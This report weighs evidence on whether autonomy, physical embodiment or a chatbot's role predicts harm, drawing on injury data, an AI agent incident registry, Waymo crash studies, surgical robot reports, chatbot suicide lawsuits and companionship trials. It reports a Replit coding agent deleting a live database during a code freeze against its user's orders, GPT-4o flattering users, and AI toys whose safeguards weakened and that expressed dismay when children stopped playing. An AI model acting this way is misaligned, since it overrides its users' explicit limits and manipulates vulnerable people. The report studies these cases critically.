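The most recent national study of robot injuries ends in 2022, but American injury records have improved since then. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its injury codes for data from 2023 onwards. In December 2025, OSHA released its 2023 injury data with standard codes applied to employers' written descriptions for the first time (National Demolition Association, *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes*, 2025). Layne had hoped the Bureau's revision would give robots their own codes, which would remove the need for keyword searches. The revision also means that figures from 2023 onwards are not directly comparable with earlier ones, so a sudden change in 2023 might result from the new codes rather than a change in robot injuries.

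Even with better codes, injury records would not measure people's exposure to robots. Employers could use shift records and repair logs to estimate the hours people spend near each kind of robot, ideally with maintenance recorded separately. Delivery companies could report how far their robots travel, although a mile on a crowded pavement exposes more people than a mile on an empty one.

Near misses are even harder to count, because there is no injury to prompt a report. If the dock coordinator had pulled out the plastic and stepped back a second earlier, the forklift would have had the same fault, but no public database would have recorded it. Robots can store some of the missing evidence. Researchers who study social robots have developed an "ethical black box", which records what a robot senses and does (World Economic Forum, 2022). A log like this from the Starship robot could show whether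 it had detected a vehicle before it reversed.

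## Do more autonomous systems cause more harm?

Records of robot injuries rarely include how autonomously the machine was acting, so they can't show whether more autonomous machines are more dangerous. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public reports of incidents and security weaknesses involving AI agents, disclosed between 2022 and September 2026, and labeled each by the agent's level of autonomy. They work for Anaconda, a software company that sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge this conflict of interest.

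The main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. It excludes cases where the AI was only the target of an attack or where a person acted on its advice. A record counts as realised harm only if somebody suffered a real consequence, so a researcher's proof that an attack would work does not count. Realised harm occurred in 8 percent of the records about assistants, 8 percent of those about systems that ask for approval, 24 percent of those about semi-autonomous systems and 54 percent of those about fully autonomous ones.

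One semi-autonomous record is about a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software. In July 2025 the agent reportedly deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, after its user repeatedly told it not to change anything. Kumar and colleagues call the agent semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without asking for approval, but within a task the user gave it.

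The four percentages are shares of published reports, and people publish reports for different reasons, so the percentages don't measure the risk of using each kind of system.

### Adjusting for how each event became public

The registry sorts events by how they came to light. Some were attacks observed in the wild, and others were safety failures with no attacker, like Replit's. The rest were weaknesses that someone reported to the vendor (responsible disclosures) or that researchers demonstrated. In the full catalogue, 179 of the 202 attacks and safety failures caused harm, compared with 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations.

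These routes are spread very unevenly across autonomy levels. Only 7 of the 83 assistant records are attacks or safety failures, compared with 33 of the 59 fully autonomous records. Security researchers have spent a lot of time probing assistants, and each weakness they publish adds an assistant record that involves no harm.

A standard way to deal with this is to estimate the share of each group that would involve harm if its records had come from the four routes in the same proportions as the whole catalogue. The table gives these estimates for the two ends of the scale.

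| Route | Share of full catalogue | Assistant records with harm | Fully autonomous records with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 22.6% | 2 of 3 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure | 18.9% | 4 of 4 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure | 40.9% | 1 of 57 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 17.7% | 0 of 19 | 1 of 6 |
| Before adjustment | | 7 of 83 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |
| After adjustment | | 35% | 43% |

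For assistants, the adjusted figure is 0.226 × 2/3 + 0.189 × 1 + 0.409 × 1/57 + 0.177 × 0, or about 0.35. The steep rise almost disappeared when Kumar and colleagues made the same adjustment using all 487 records. They got 42 percent for assistants, 41 for approval-gated systems, 34 for semi-autonomous systems and 45 for fully autonomous ones.

This doesn't establish that autonomy is harmless. How an event becomes public depends partly on whether it hurt anyone. If autonomous agents do cause more harm, the harmful cases will enter the registry as attacks and safety failures, and holding the proportion of such cases constant will hide part of the effect. Kumar and colleagues warn that the adjustment is not causal.

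They also warn that some of the groups are tiny. Among the 336 records, the approval-gated group has one attack in the wild and one safety failure, and both caused harm. Its adjusted share on those records is 41 percent, but it would have been 19 percent if the attack had failed.

Other problems would remain even with more records. Nobody knows how many tasks agents of each kind completed without trouble, so the rate of harm per task can't be calculated. A single security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them involving harm, and leaving it out raises the overall share of records that involve harm from 24 to 31 percent. The autonomy label also depends on what the agent did in the event, not on what the product normally allows. If a product that usually asks for approval skipped that step and deleted a file, the record would count as more autonomous.

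The registry is more useful for finding out what safety tests miss. It contains 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused harm. Kumar and colleagues compared these with InjecAgent, a well-known security test for agents, and found that all 1,054 of its cases involve an attacker's hidden instructions. Passing every case would therefore give a developer no evidence that an agent would respect a code freeze.

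### Counting crashes with and without a supervisor

Cars look like a better test because American companies have to report crashes. If autonomy makes systems more dangerous, Level 4 cars, which drive without a supervisor, should crash more often per mile than supervised Level 2 cars.

Official crash counts can't show whether harm increases with autonomy. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, applies stricter reporting rules to Levels 3 to 5, as its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains. If a crash injures nobody and sets off no airbag but leaves a vehicle needing a tow, the operator of a driverless car must report it, but the maker of a Level 2 car doesn't have to. Driverless cars also record and transmit a lot of data, whereas private owners drive most Level 2 cars, and the manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it.

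Companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far they travel. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes Tesla's large share of Level 2 crash reports more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Better data transmission probably also raises Tesla's count, since NHTSA notes that a manufacturer with good data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

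### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, voluntarily publishes its mileage, so researchers can compare its cars with human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, made this comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines*.

The main difficulty was that companies had to report very minor contacts, while people often don't report even real crashes to the police. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on the door. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. The researchers compared these cars with human drivers in the same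 urban areas, excluding motorways because Waymo did not yet run driverless cars on them.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Car hits the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Car is hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |
| Involves an injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
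| Involves a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher |

The overall difference is far too large to be chance. The figure for cyclists is based on three crashes and is compatible with a range from 62 percent fewer crashes to almost four times as many. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but human drivers would have had only about one in 50 million miles, so this is weak evidence about deaths. The results also varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to slightly more in Austin, where Waymo had driven much less.

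Part of the difference in injuries arises because the Waymo was empty in almost half of the 64 crashes, so there was nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared automated cars from all companies with human-driven ones and estimated that empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap in how often a crash injured someone. Having nobody inside prevents injuries, but it doesn't make the car better at avoiding collisions.

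Studies using other methods also found less harm from autonomous cars than from human drivers. The largest peer-reviewed comparison, which a team at Waymo published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. Jang reports that its biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on federal reporting rules. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent when the comparison included only people driving the newest cars.

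Autonomy also seems to change which crashes happen, much as a robot's body affects which injuries it causes. Jang found that crashes involving a single vehicle, or a vehicle turning across another's path, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into it. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Teoh and colleagues found no sign that driverless cars are hit from behind unusually often, as we would expect if abrupt braking explained the difference.

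These results show that one company's highly autonomous cars crash less than people do, but not whether they would crash even less with a supervisor on board. Waymo also had 25 police-reportable crashes while a person was supervising the automation. Comparing the supervised and driverless crash rates would be an unusually good test, because the cars are so similar, but Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so the supervised rate can't be calculated.

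We also can't assume that other Level 4 cars are as safe as Waymo's. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped running driverless cars that month. Teoh and colleagues judged 35 percent of Cruise's reported crashes to be police-reportable, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's, but they could not calculate Cruise's crash rate without its mileage. Both companies' cars were Level 4, so a rule based only on level would have treated them the same.

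### Did driverless cars get safer in 2025?

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate changes in risk from growth in driving for all cars at Levels 3 to 5. Incidents reported to NHTSA rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that mileage rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles.

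The 2025 estimate depends on Waymo's share of all automated driving, which could be 49 or 68 percent depending on the source. The rate would be about 4.4 with the lower share and about 7.5 with the higher one, and it falls in either case. Mengesha and colleagues averaged the two results.

A change in the reporting rules is harder to dismiss. From 16 June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report minor crashes only above a threshold of property damage, and it stopped most duplicate reports. At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 incidents, about 740 more than companies reported. Since Teoh and colleagues judged 78 percent of the earlier incidents too minor for the police, the new threshold could explain much of that shortfall. Mengesha and colleagues did not correct for it, so their figures are poor evidence that the cars improved, though they still give good reason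 to think that rising counts can mislead.

### Why people supervise reliable automation poorly

Many safety rules rely on a person to watch a machine and catch its mistakes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes why this can fail in Level 2 cars. Drivers lose attention because supervising is monotonous, and many trust the system too much.

Both problems get worse as the system improves. Suppose a car makes a dangerous steering mistake once every 20,000 miles. A driver who uses the system for 10,000 miles a year will have to correct it about once every two years. Looking away on any other day has no consequences, so the driver gradually comes to believe it's safe.

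Psychologists were studying the effect well before self-driving cars. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. People noticed only about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the gauges did well, which suggests that the others had sensibly but dangerously shifted their attention to their other work.

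Lisanne Bainbridge also pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators who rarely control a process by hand lose the skill to do it, yet they have to take over from the automation when something unusual goes wrong. They may then have only seconds to work out what is happening and take the right action.

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Federal investigators concluded that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for not adequately supervising its drivers or addressing their complacency. The criticism of Uber matters for safety duties because a company that relies on a person to catch mistakes can foresee that the person's attention will drift.

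A company can at least measure how often its human reviewers miss things they should catch. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener notices. A company whose staff approve an AI agent's payments could similarly plant forged bills and count how many they catch.

### Surgical robots

Most surgical robots have little autonomy, so if low autonomy made machines safe, these robots should have a good safety record. With the best-known one, da Vinci, the surgeon moves a pair of controls at a console, and the instruments inside the patient copy those movements. A 2024 review by Audrey Lee, Turner Baker and colleagues covered 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. It put 86 percent at the lowest of five levels of autonomy. Only 6 percent reached the third level, at which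 the robot proposes a way to do the task and the surgeon approves it.

The FDA nevertheless holds thousands of reports about these machines. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 of them, from 2000 to 2013, in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016). The reports described 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments had fallen into patients, electricity had arced from instruments, and some instruments had moved when the surgeon didn't intend it, none of which requires a robot to have any autonomy.

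Surgeons carried out about 1.75 million robotic operations in that period, so there were roughly 88 reports of injury or death per 100,000 operations. The rate at which the robots injure people could be lower, because some patients would have died in any operation and a report doesn't establish that the robot was to blame. It could also be higher, because many injuries are never reported to the FDA. Manufacturers and hospitals have to report certain events, but surgeons and patients report voluntarily, and news stories and lawsuits can prompt people to report old cases. The FDA warns that its database can't show how often a device causes harm.

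The counts would be larger today even if the risk had stayed the same. Da Vinci's maker, Intuitive Surgical, reported about 2.7 million operations in 2024, more than in those first fourteen years combined.

A fair test would compare similar patients who had the same operation with robots at different levels of autonomy. Researchers can hardly do that yet because so few robots are above the lowest level. The reports do show that patients can be hurt in many ways even when a person directly controls the robot. A lighter duty for directly controlled machines would require too little of these robots' makers to address broken instruments.

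### A model of how automation turns failures into harm

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a way to state the effect of autonomy precisely. They write the expected loss from one decision as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm given the level of automation A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. Automation matters through P(H | F, A), because a wrong decision that a person stops in time is still a failure but causes no harm.

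The model rates a system's level of automation from 0 to 1. It scores who decides, how easily a person can override the system and how quickly someone would notice a failure, then uses the worst of the three scores. An agent that asks permission for every payment would therefore still count as highly automated if nobody could tell a bad payment from a good one.

The paper's worked example is a bank that uses AI to decide 1,000 loan applications a month. The AI fails on 3 percent of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85 percent of failures cause harm, which gives 25.5 harmful decisions and an expected loss of $1,275,000. With human review, 15 percent do, which gives 4.5 harmful decisions and an expected loss of $225,000. If the reviewers cost $100,000 a month, the bank is $950,000 better off with them.

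These numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers catch 85 percent of failures. In the model, that share doesn't depend on how often the AI fails, but the research on complacency suggests that the two are linked. Suppose the bank improves its AI until it fails in only 0.3 percent of cases, and the reviewers, who now almost never see a mistake, catch 15 percent of failures instead of 85. Harmful decisions fall from 4.5 a month to about 2.6, a drop of less than half, even though the AI fails a tenth as often.

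The model also assumes that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that this may be wrong, for instance if companies test highly automated systems more thoroughly. Driving suggests a more basic problem, which is that the model doesn't account for the failures humans cause. A human driver catches some failures but causes others. Waymo's record makes sense if removing the driver prevents more failures than the driver would have caught.

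Srivastava and Sah claim too much when they use their formula to estimate how likely a single disaster was. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. They put that loss into the formula and infer that the deployment had about a 98 percent chance of failing. But the formula gives an average over many deployments, and one loss can't show how likely it was.

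The paper leaves testing the model to others but describes what a test would need. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a threefold difference in harm, researchers would need more than 500 incidents from several industries, including at least 75 from systems with little automation. Experts would have to rate the automation in each incident and largely agree on the ratings. The test would also require the severity of each loss, the number of systems in use, and logs of failures caught before they did damage. The Agent Incident Registry has nearly enough incidents, with 487 records, but it has no count of systems in use and too little information on financial losses.

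Firms that automate heavily may differ from others in how much risk they accept. Srivastava and Sah suggest looking for rules that change the amount of supervision and little else. For example, if a law requires human review of loans above a certain size, researchers could compare loans just above the limit with loans just below it.

Utah's acne pilot includes a change of this kind. Physicians approve prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, then review them afterwards for the next 400. If the AI stays the same, the physicians' corrections would show how often it fails at each stage, and the patients' outcomes would show how many failures did harm. But if advance approval cut harmful prescriptions from 3 percent to 1 percent, there would be about one among the first 100 patients and about twelve among the next 400. With so few patients, chance could easily account for the difference.

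## Does the role predict harm when no machine touches anyone?

A companion chatbot cannot physically injure anyone, and it usually does nothing until its user writes. If safety duties depended only on embodiment or autonomy, its maker would have very few. Yet families have filed dozens of lawsuits over deaths and breakdowns that they attribute to chatbots. The two best-known cases are useful to compare because one company sold its chatbots as characters to talk to and the other sold a general assistant.

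### A chatbot sold as a character

Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play real or fictional people. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, talked for months to one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company (Character Technologies), its two founders and Google. Her claims and those of other families included negligence, wrongful death and product liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Another family alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself.

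In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let much of Garcia's case go ahead. The company had argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots produce, but she was "not prepared" to call that output speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU. She also treated the app as a product because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). A judge at this stage assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so neither ruling established that the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

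No court is likely to decide that question now, because the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia. ABC17 News reported that they had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms are undisclosed, and the filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

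By then Character.AI had announced a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18. The families' lawyers worried about how the company would enforce the ban and how suddenly losing a character would affect teenagers who depended on it.

### A homework helper that became a confidant

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old in California. According to his parents' complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024, came to confide in it about his suicidal thoughts, and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes this theory as a familiar doctrine in a novel situation. They also allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content.

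OpenAI denies that its product was responsible. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before he used it. No court has ruled on either account.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve similar cases, including *Raine*, so that one judge could manage them together. In July the plaintiffs' lawyers predicted there would be 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service", and if the court agrees, the families would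 lose their strict liability claims and have to prove carelessness.

One of the newer plaintiffs is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork and photo captions. His father alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot took on the role of a philosophy mentor, and that it did not end the conversation when he later wrote about suicide. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes another pending case, in which parents in North Carolina allege that Google's Gemini, on a laptop issued by their 13-year-old daughter's school, became a "life-threatening obsession".

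If these allegations are accurate, the assigned role would have been a poor predictor of harm. A law limited to products marketed as companions would have covered Setzer but neither Raine nor Habib, because nobody sold ChatGPT or a school laptop as a companion.

The assigned role might still predict the rate of harm. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in 2025, and its five settled cases amount to 0.25 per million. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that autumn, so its 33 coordinated cases amount to 0.04 per million, about a sixth of Character.AI's rate. But these are rates of lawsuits, which depend on lawyers and publicity as well as on injuries. Character.AI's users also tend to be younger, so their age could explain the difference, rather than the product's role.

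Risk also depends on the model, so two assistants with the same role could carry quite different risks. The coordinated cases arose from GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, and OpenAI withdrew an update to that model in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states also cite flattery, along with imitated emotion, as evidence that the company worked to build dependency. The states' main charge, however, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and they could pursue that charge whatever role ChatGPT fills.

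### What OpenAI found among its users

Lawsuits provide no information about users who never sue. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of serious distress in their conversations. The last column gives the number of people those percentages imply for 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
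|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures show that a general assistant has the role of confidant for a very large number of people in crisis, but not that it caused their crises. Suicidal thoughts are common. A US government survey estimated that 1.4 percent of adults, or 3.7 million people, made a suicide plan in 2023. Any service with hundreds of millions of users would receive messages about suicide every week, even if it had no effect on anyone.

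A weekly share also doesn't show whether the same people return. If 1.2 million people wrote about suicide each week, the total over a year could range from 1.2 million, if they were always the same people, to about 62 million, if they were different people every week. The same people returning would be more worrying as a sign of dependence, while different people each week might mean that most got through a bad week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare enough to be hard to measure, so small changes in how it detects them could change the numbers a lot.

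OpenAI also reported that a new version of its model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of its standards in these areas. This figure measures the chatbot's behaviour. To learn whether users were better off, the company would have to follow them over time, preferably releasing a new feature to a random half of them first.

### Trials of companionship

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment of this kind, run by a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time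 spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

The personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones but less emotional dependence, which suggests that a confidant's role is not harmful in itself. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence. The voice versions at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank with heavier use.

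In the trial's clearest pattern, people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not assign how long people used it, though, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. People who tended to form strong attachments, or who saw the AI as a possible friend, were also more likely to fare badly. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one at all made people lonelier. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, which is very different from confiding in an assistant every night.

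A later trial came closer to varying the role itself. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make its behaviour more or less relationship-seeking. In experiments with more than 3,500 people, the relationship-seeking versions were appealing at first but became less so over four weeks, even as signs of attachment grew and people became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

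This is the best evidence that companion-like behaviour causes something regulators might worry about, because participants were assigned to versions at random. But growing attachment without any benefit is much less serious than a breakdown or a death, and a few thousand volunteers are far too few to detect an effect on such rare events.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) did include a group without a chatbot. For ten minutes a day over three weeks, 183 people either talked to Replika or played word games. The study found no significant difference between the groups in social health or relationships. But people who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships.

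Other studies have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues, found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The researchers measured loneliness soon after each conversation, which may explain why studies of lasting effects look less encouraging. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said it had stopped them from attempting suicide or thinking about it. The survey relied on the students' own accounts and had no comparison group, but a regulator who counts only the deaths would miss people who say a chatbot helped them.

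The strongest results come from a chatbot in a more demanding role, Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth built to provide therapy. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to Therabot or to a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about six points on a 27-point scale among users, compared with less than three points on the waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in. The users were vulnerable and the role was intimate, yet users improved on average, so neither feature is enough to predict harm. Part of the improvement may have come from receiving any attention, which people on the waiting list did not get.

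### 1,331 incidents involving children

Most of these trials enrolled adults, while many of the lawsuits concern children. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. They took 1,143 from the OECD's incident monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two team members independently labelled each incident with one main harm to the child, one wider harm to society and one main failure, meaning the problem most directly involved.

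| Main harm to the child | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, dignity and social identity | 475 | 36% |
| Psychological | 409 | 31% |
| Autonomy, such as wrongful detention | 135 | 10% |
| Physical and health | 85 | 6% |
| Privacy and identity | 75 | 6% |
| Other | 40 | 3% |
| Too little information | 112 | 8% |

The most common failure was violating contextual norms (398 incidents), which covers systems used in settings where they break expectations about safety or suitability for children. Malicious use came next with 228 incidents, followed by breaches of rules or governance with 227. The failure closest to the companion role, "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design", accounted for 146 incidents, or 11 percent.

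On these figures, the role a system plays in a child's life explains only part of the harm. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the total. In one, pupils at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so it had no role in their lives from which anyone could have predicted the harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, similarly found that most of the 499 generative AI incidents they studied harmed people who were not users.

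The companion role is also less prominent among the psychological harms than one might expect. Only 49 of those 409 incidents have overreliance or misleading design as the main failure. The most common psychological harm is addiction or compulsive use, a category that includes social media feeds as well as chatbots. But the psychological count leaves out some of the worst cases. Jiao and colleagues classify Setzer's death, for example, as a physical harm because of its outcome.

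The two coders labelled a sample of 150 incidents. Before they settled their disagreements, their agreement was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, and the researchers call their findings about failures provisional. The coders agreed less, at 0.58 on a similar scale, about whether a case was a worst-case possibility or a confirmed harm. Each incident is assigned only one main failure, so a companion app that also broke a privacy rule might count only under governance.

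The sources are a bigger problem. The OECD's monitor supplied 86 percent of the incidents. Li and colleagues, whose method the child study adapts, excluded that monitor because it collects reports automatically and defines an incident more broadly. Both teams also warn that such databases tend to miss harms that build up slowly, such as a girl's growing dependence on her maths tutor. So the 11 percent is probably too low for companions, by an unknown amount.

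### What a body adds to a role

Physical harm is the main harm in only 85 of the children's incidents, and these include deaths linked to chatbots. Few children spend time near robots, so this count is weak evidence of how dangerous a robot is to a child who does. A body might also matter by making people more willing to trust and obey the system that has it, which the count doesn't measure.

Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) had people move books around an office with the help of a humanoid robot, which was either in the room or on a live video screen. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases, but they were more likely to comply with a strange request, to put a pile of books in the rubbish, if it was in the room. In the 33 experiments that Jamy Li reviewed in 2015, people mostly found a robot more persuasive, and judged it more favourably, when it was in the room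 with them than when it was on a screen.

A body can therefore make bad advice more dangerous, even if it is too weak to hurt anyone. If the home-care humanoid wrongly tells the old woman to skip her evening pill, she may be more likely to obey it than a phone app. The same effect would help when the advice is good. However, most of these experiments were short, and participants may have complied partly because the robot was new to them.

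In an experiment by Robinette and colleagues (2016), a robot labelled as an emergency guide led each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it took a wrong turn and wandered around another room on the way. The researchers then simulated a fire by setting off an alarm and filling the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot to an exit they had never used, although they could have left by the door they came in through. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot directed people towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most of them did not leave the way they had come.

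*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, which reports this, is at least as much about roles as about the power of robots, though it is often cited as evidence of the latter. The robot did nothing physically impressive, but it had a label and stood where a guide would stand, and people had to decide quickly. Some may also have guessed that a university would not really endanger them. The study didn't compare the robot with a screen or loudspeaker giving the same directions, so it can't show how much of the trust came from the robot's body.

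A robot can serve as a companion with almost no intelligence. In a trial with 40 residents of a care facility in New Zealand, Robinson and colleagues (2013) found that loneliness fell among those who spent time with Paro, a robotic seal, compared with those who did other activities. Paro moves and makes noises but does not converse, so it can't give bad medical advice or encourage a delusion. Its maker therefore avoids the main risks in the chatbot lawsuits.

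### Teddy bears that talk

AI toys combine a soft, harmless body with a role that children trust. *Trouble in Toyland*, a November 2025 report by the American consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, describes tests of several. The worst was Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told the testers where they might find matches and knives at home and discussed sexual topics in detail. Its safeguards weakened as conversations got longer. Some toys also expressed dismay when the tester wanted to stop playing.

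OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access, and FoloToy withdrew the bear but returned it to sale soon after a safety review. In January 2026 Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, advised parents not to give AI toys to children aged five or younger.

Such tests show what a toy can do when adults probe it, but they don't measure how often children encounter the same behaviour. For a study published in March 2026, University of Cambridge researchers watched young children play with Gabbo, a talking soft toy. They found few dramatic failures of the kind PIRG reported, but the toy often misunderstood the children or responded badly to their feelings. When one child said "I love you", it answered with a reminder to follow its guidelines. A spreadsheet assistant could give the same reply without upsetting anyone, but a company that sells a toy as a friend invites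 the child to expect a warmer reply.

The bear would easily pass a force test, but its body still affects the risk, mainly by changing who uses the model and where. GPT-4o in a browser has an age limit and a screen that a parent might glance at, but a four-year-old who can't read a warning can take the same model to bed inside the bear.

### Role, vulnerability or hours of use

No study has varied the role, the user's vulnerability and the length of use together, so any ranking of them is a judgement. For severe harm, vulnerability looks like the best predictor. Most of the deaths in these lawsuits involve someone who had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, whether the product was a companion or a homework helper. But vulnerability predicts harm better for groups than for individuals. Franklin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 50 years of research on risk factors for suicide and found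 that these factors predicted who would attempt it only slightly better than chance.

The occupied role is probably the next best predictor of harm, because it affects whether a vulnerable person confides in the system and how much weight they give its answer. The assigned role is a weaker guide to severe harm, though the trial with relationship-seeking models suggests that it predicts attachment. Total hours of use seem to be the weakest predictor, since a single bad conversation may be enough to harm a frightened teenager, while a programmer may use an assistant eight hours a day without becoming attached to it.

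The length of a single conversation is more informative about harm than total hours of use. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges, and the toy testers found the same problem. Long conversations could therefore be dangerous even if loneliness explains why people have them.

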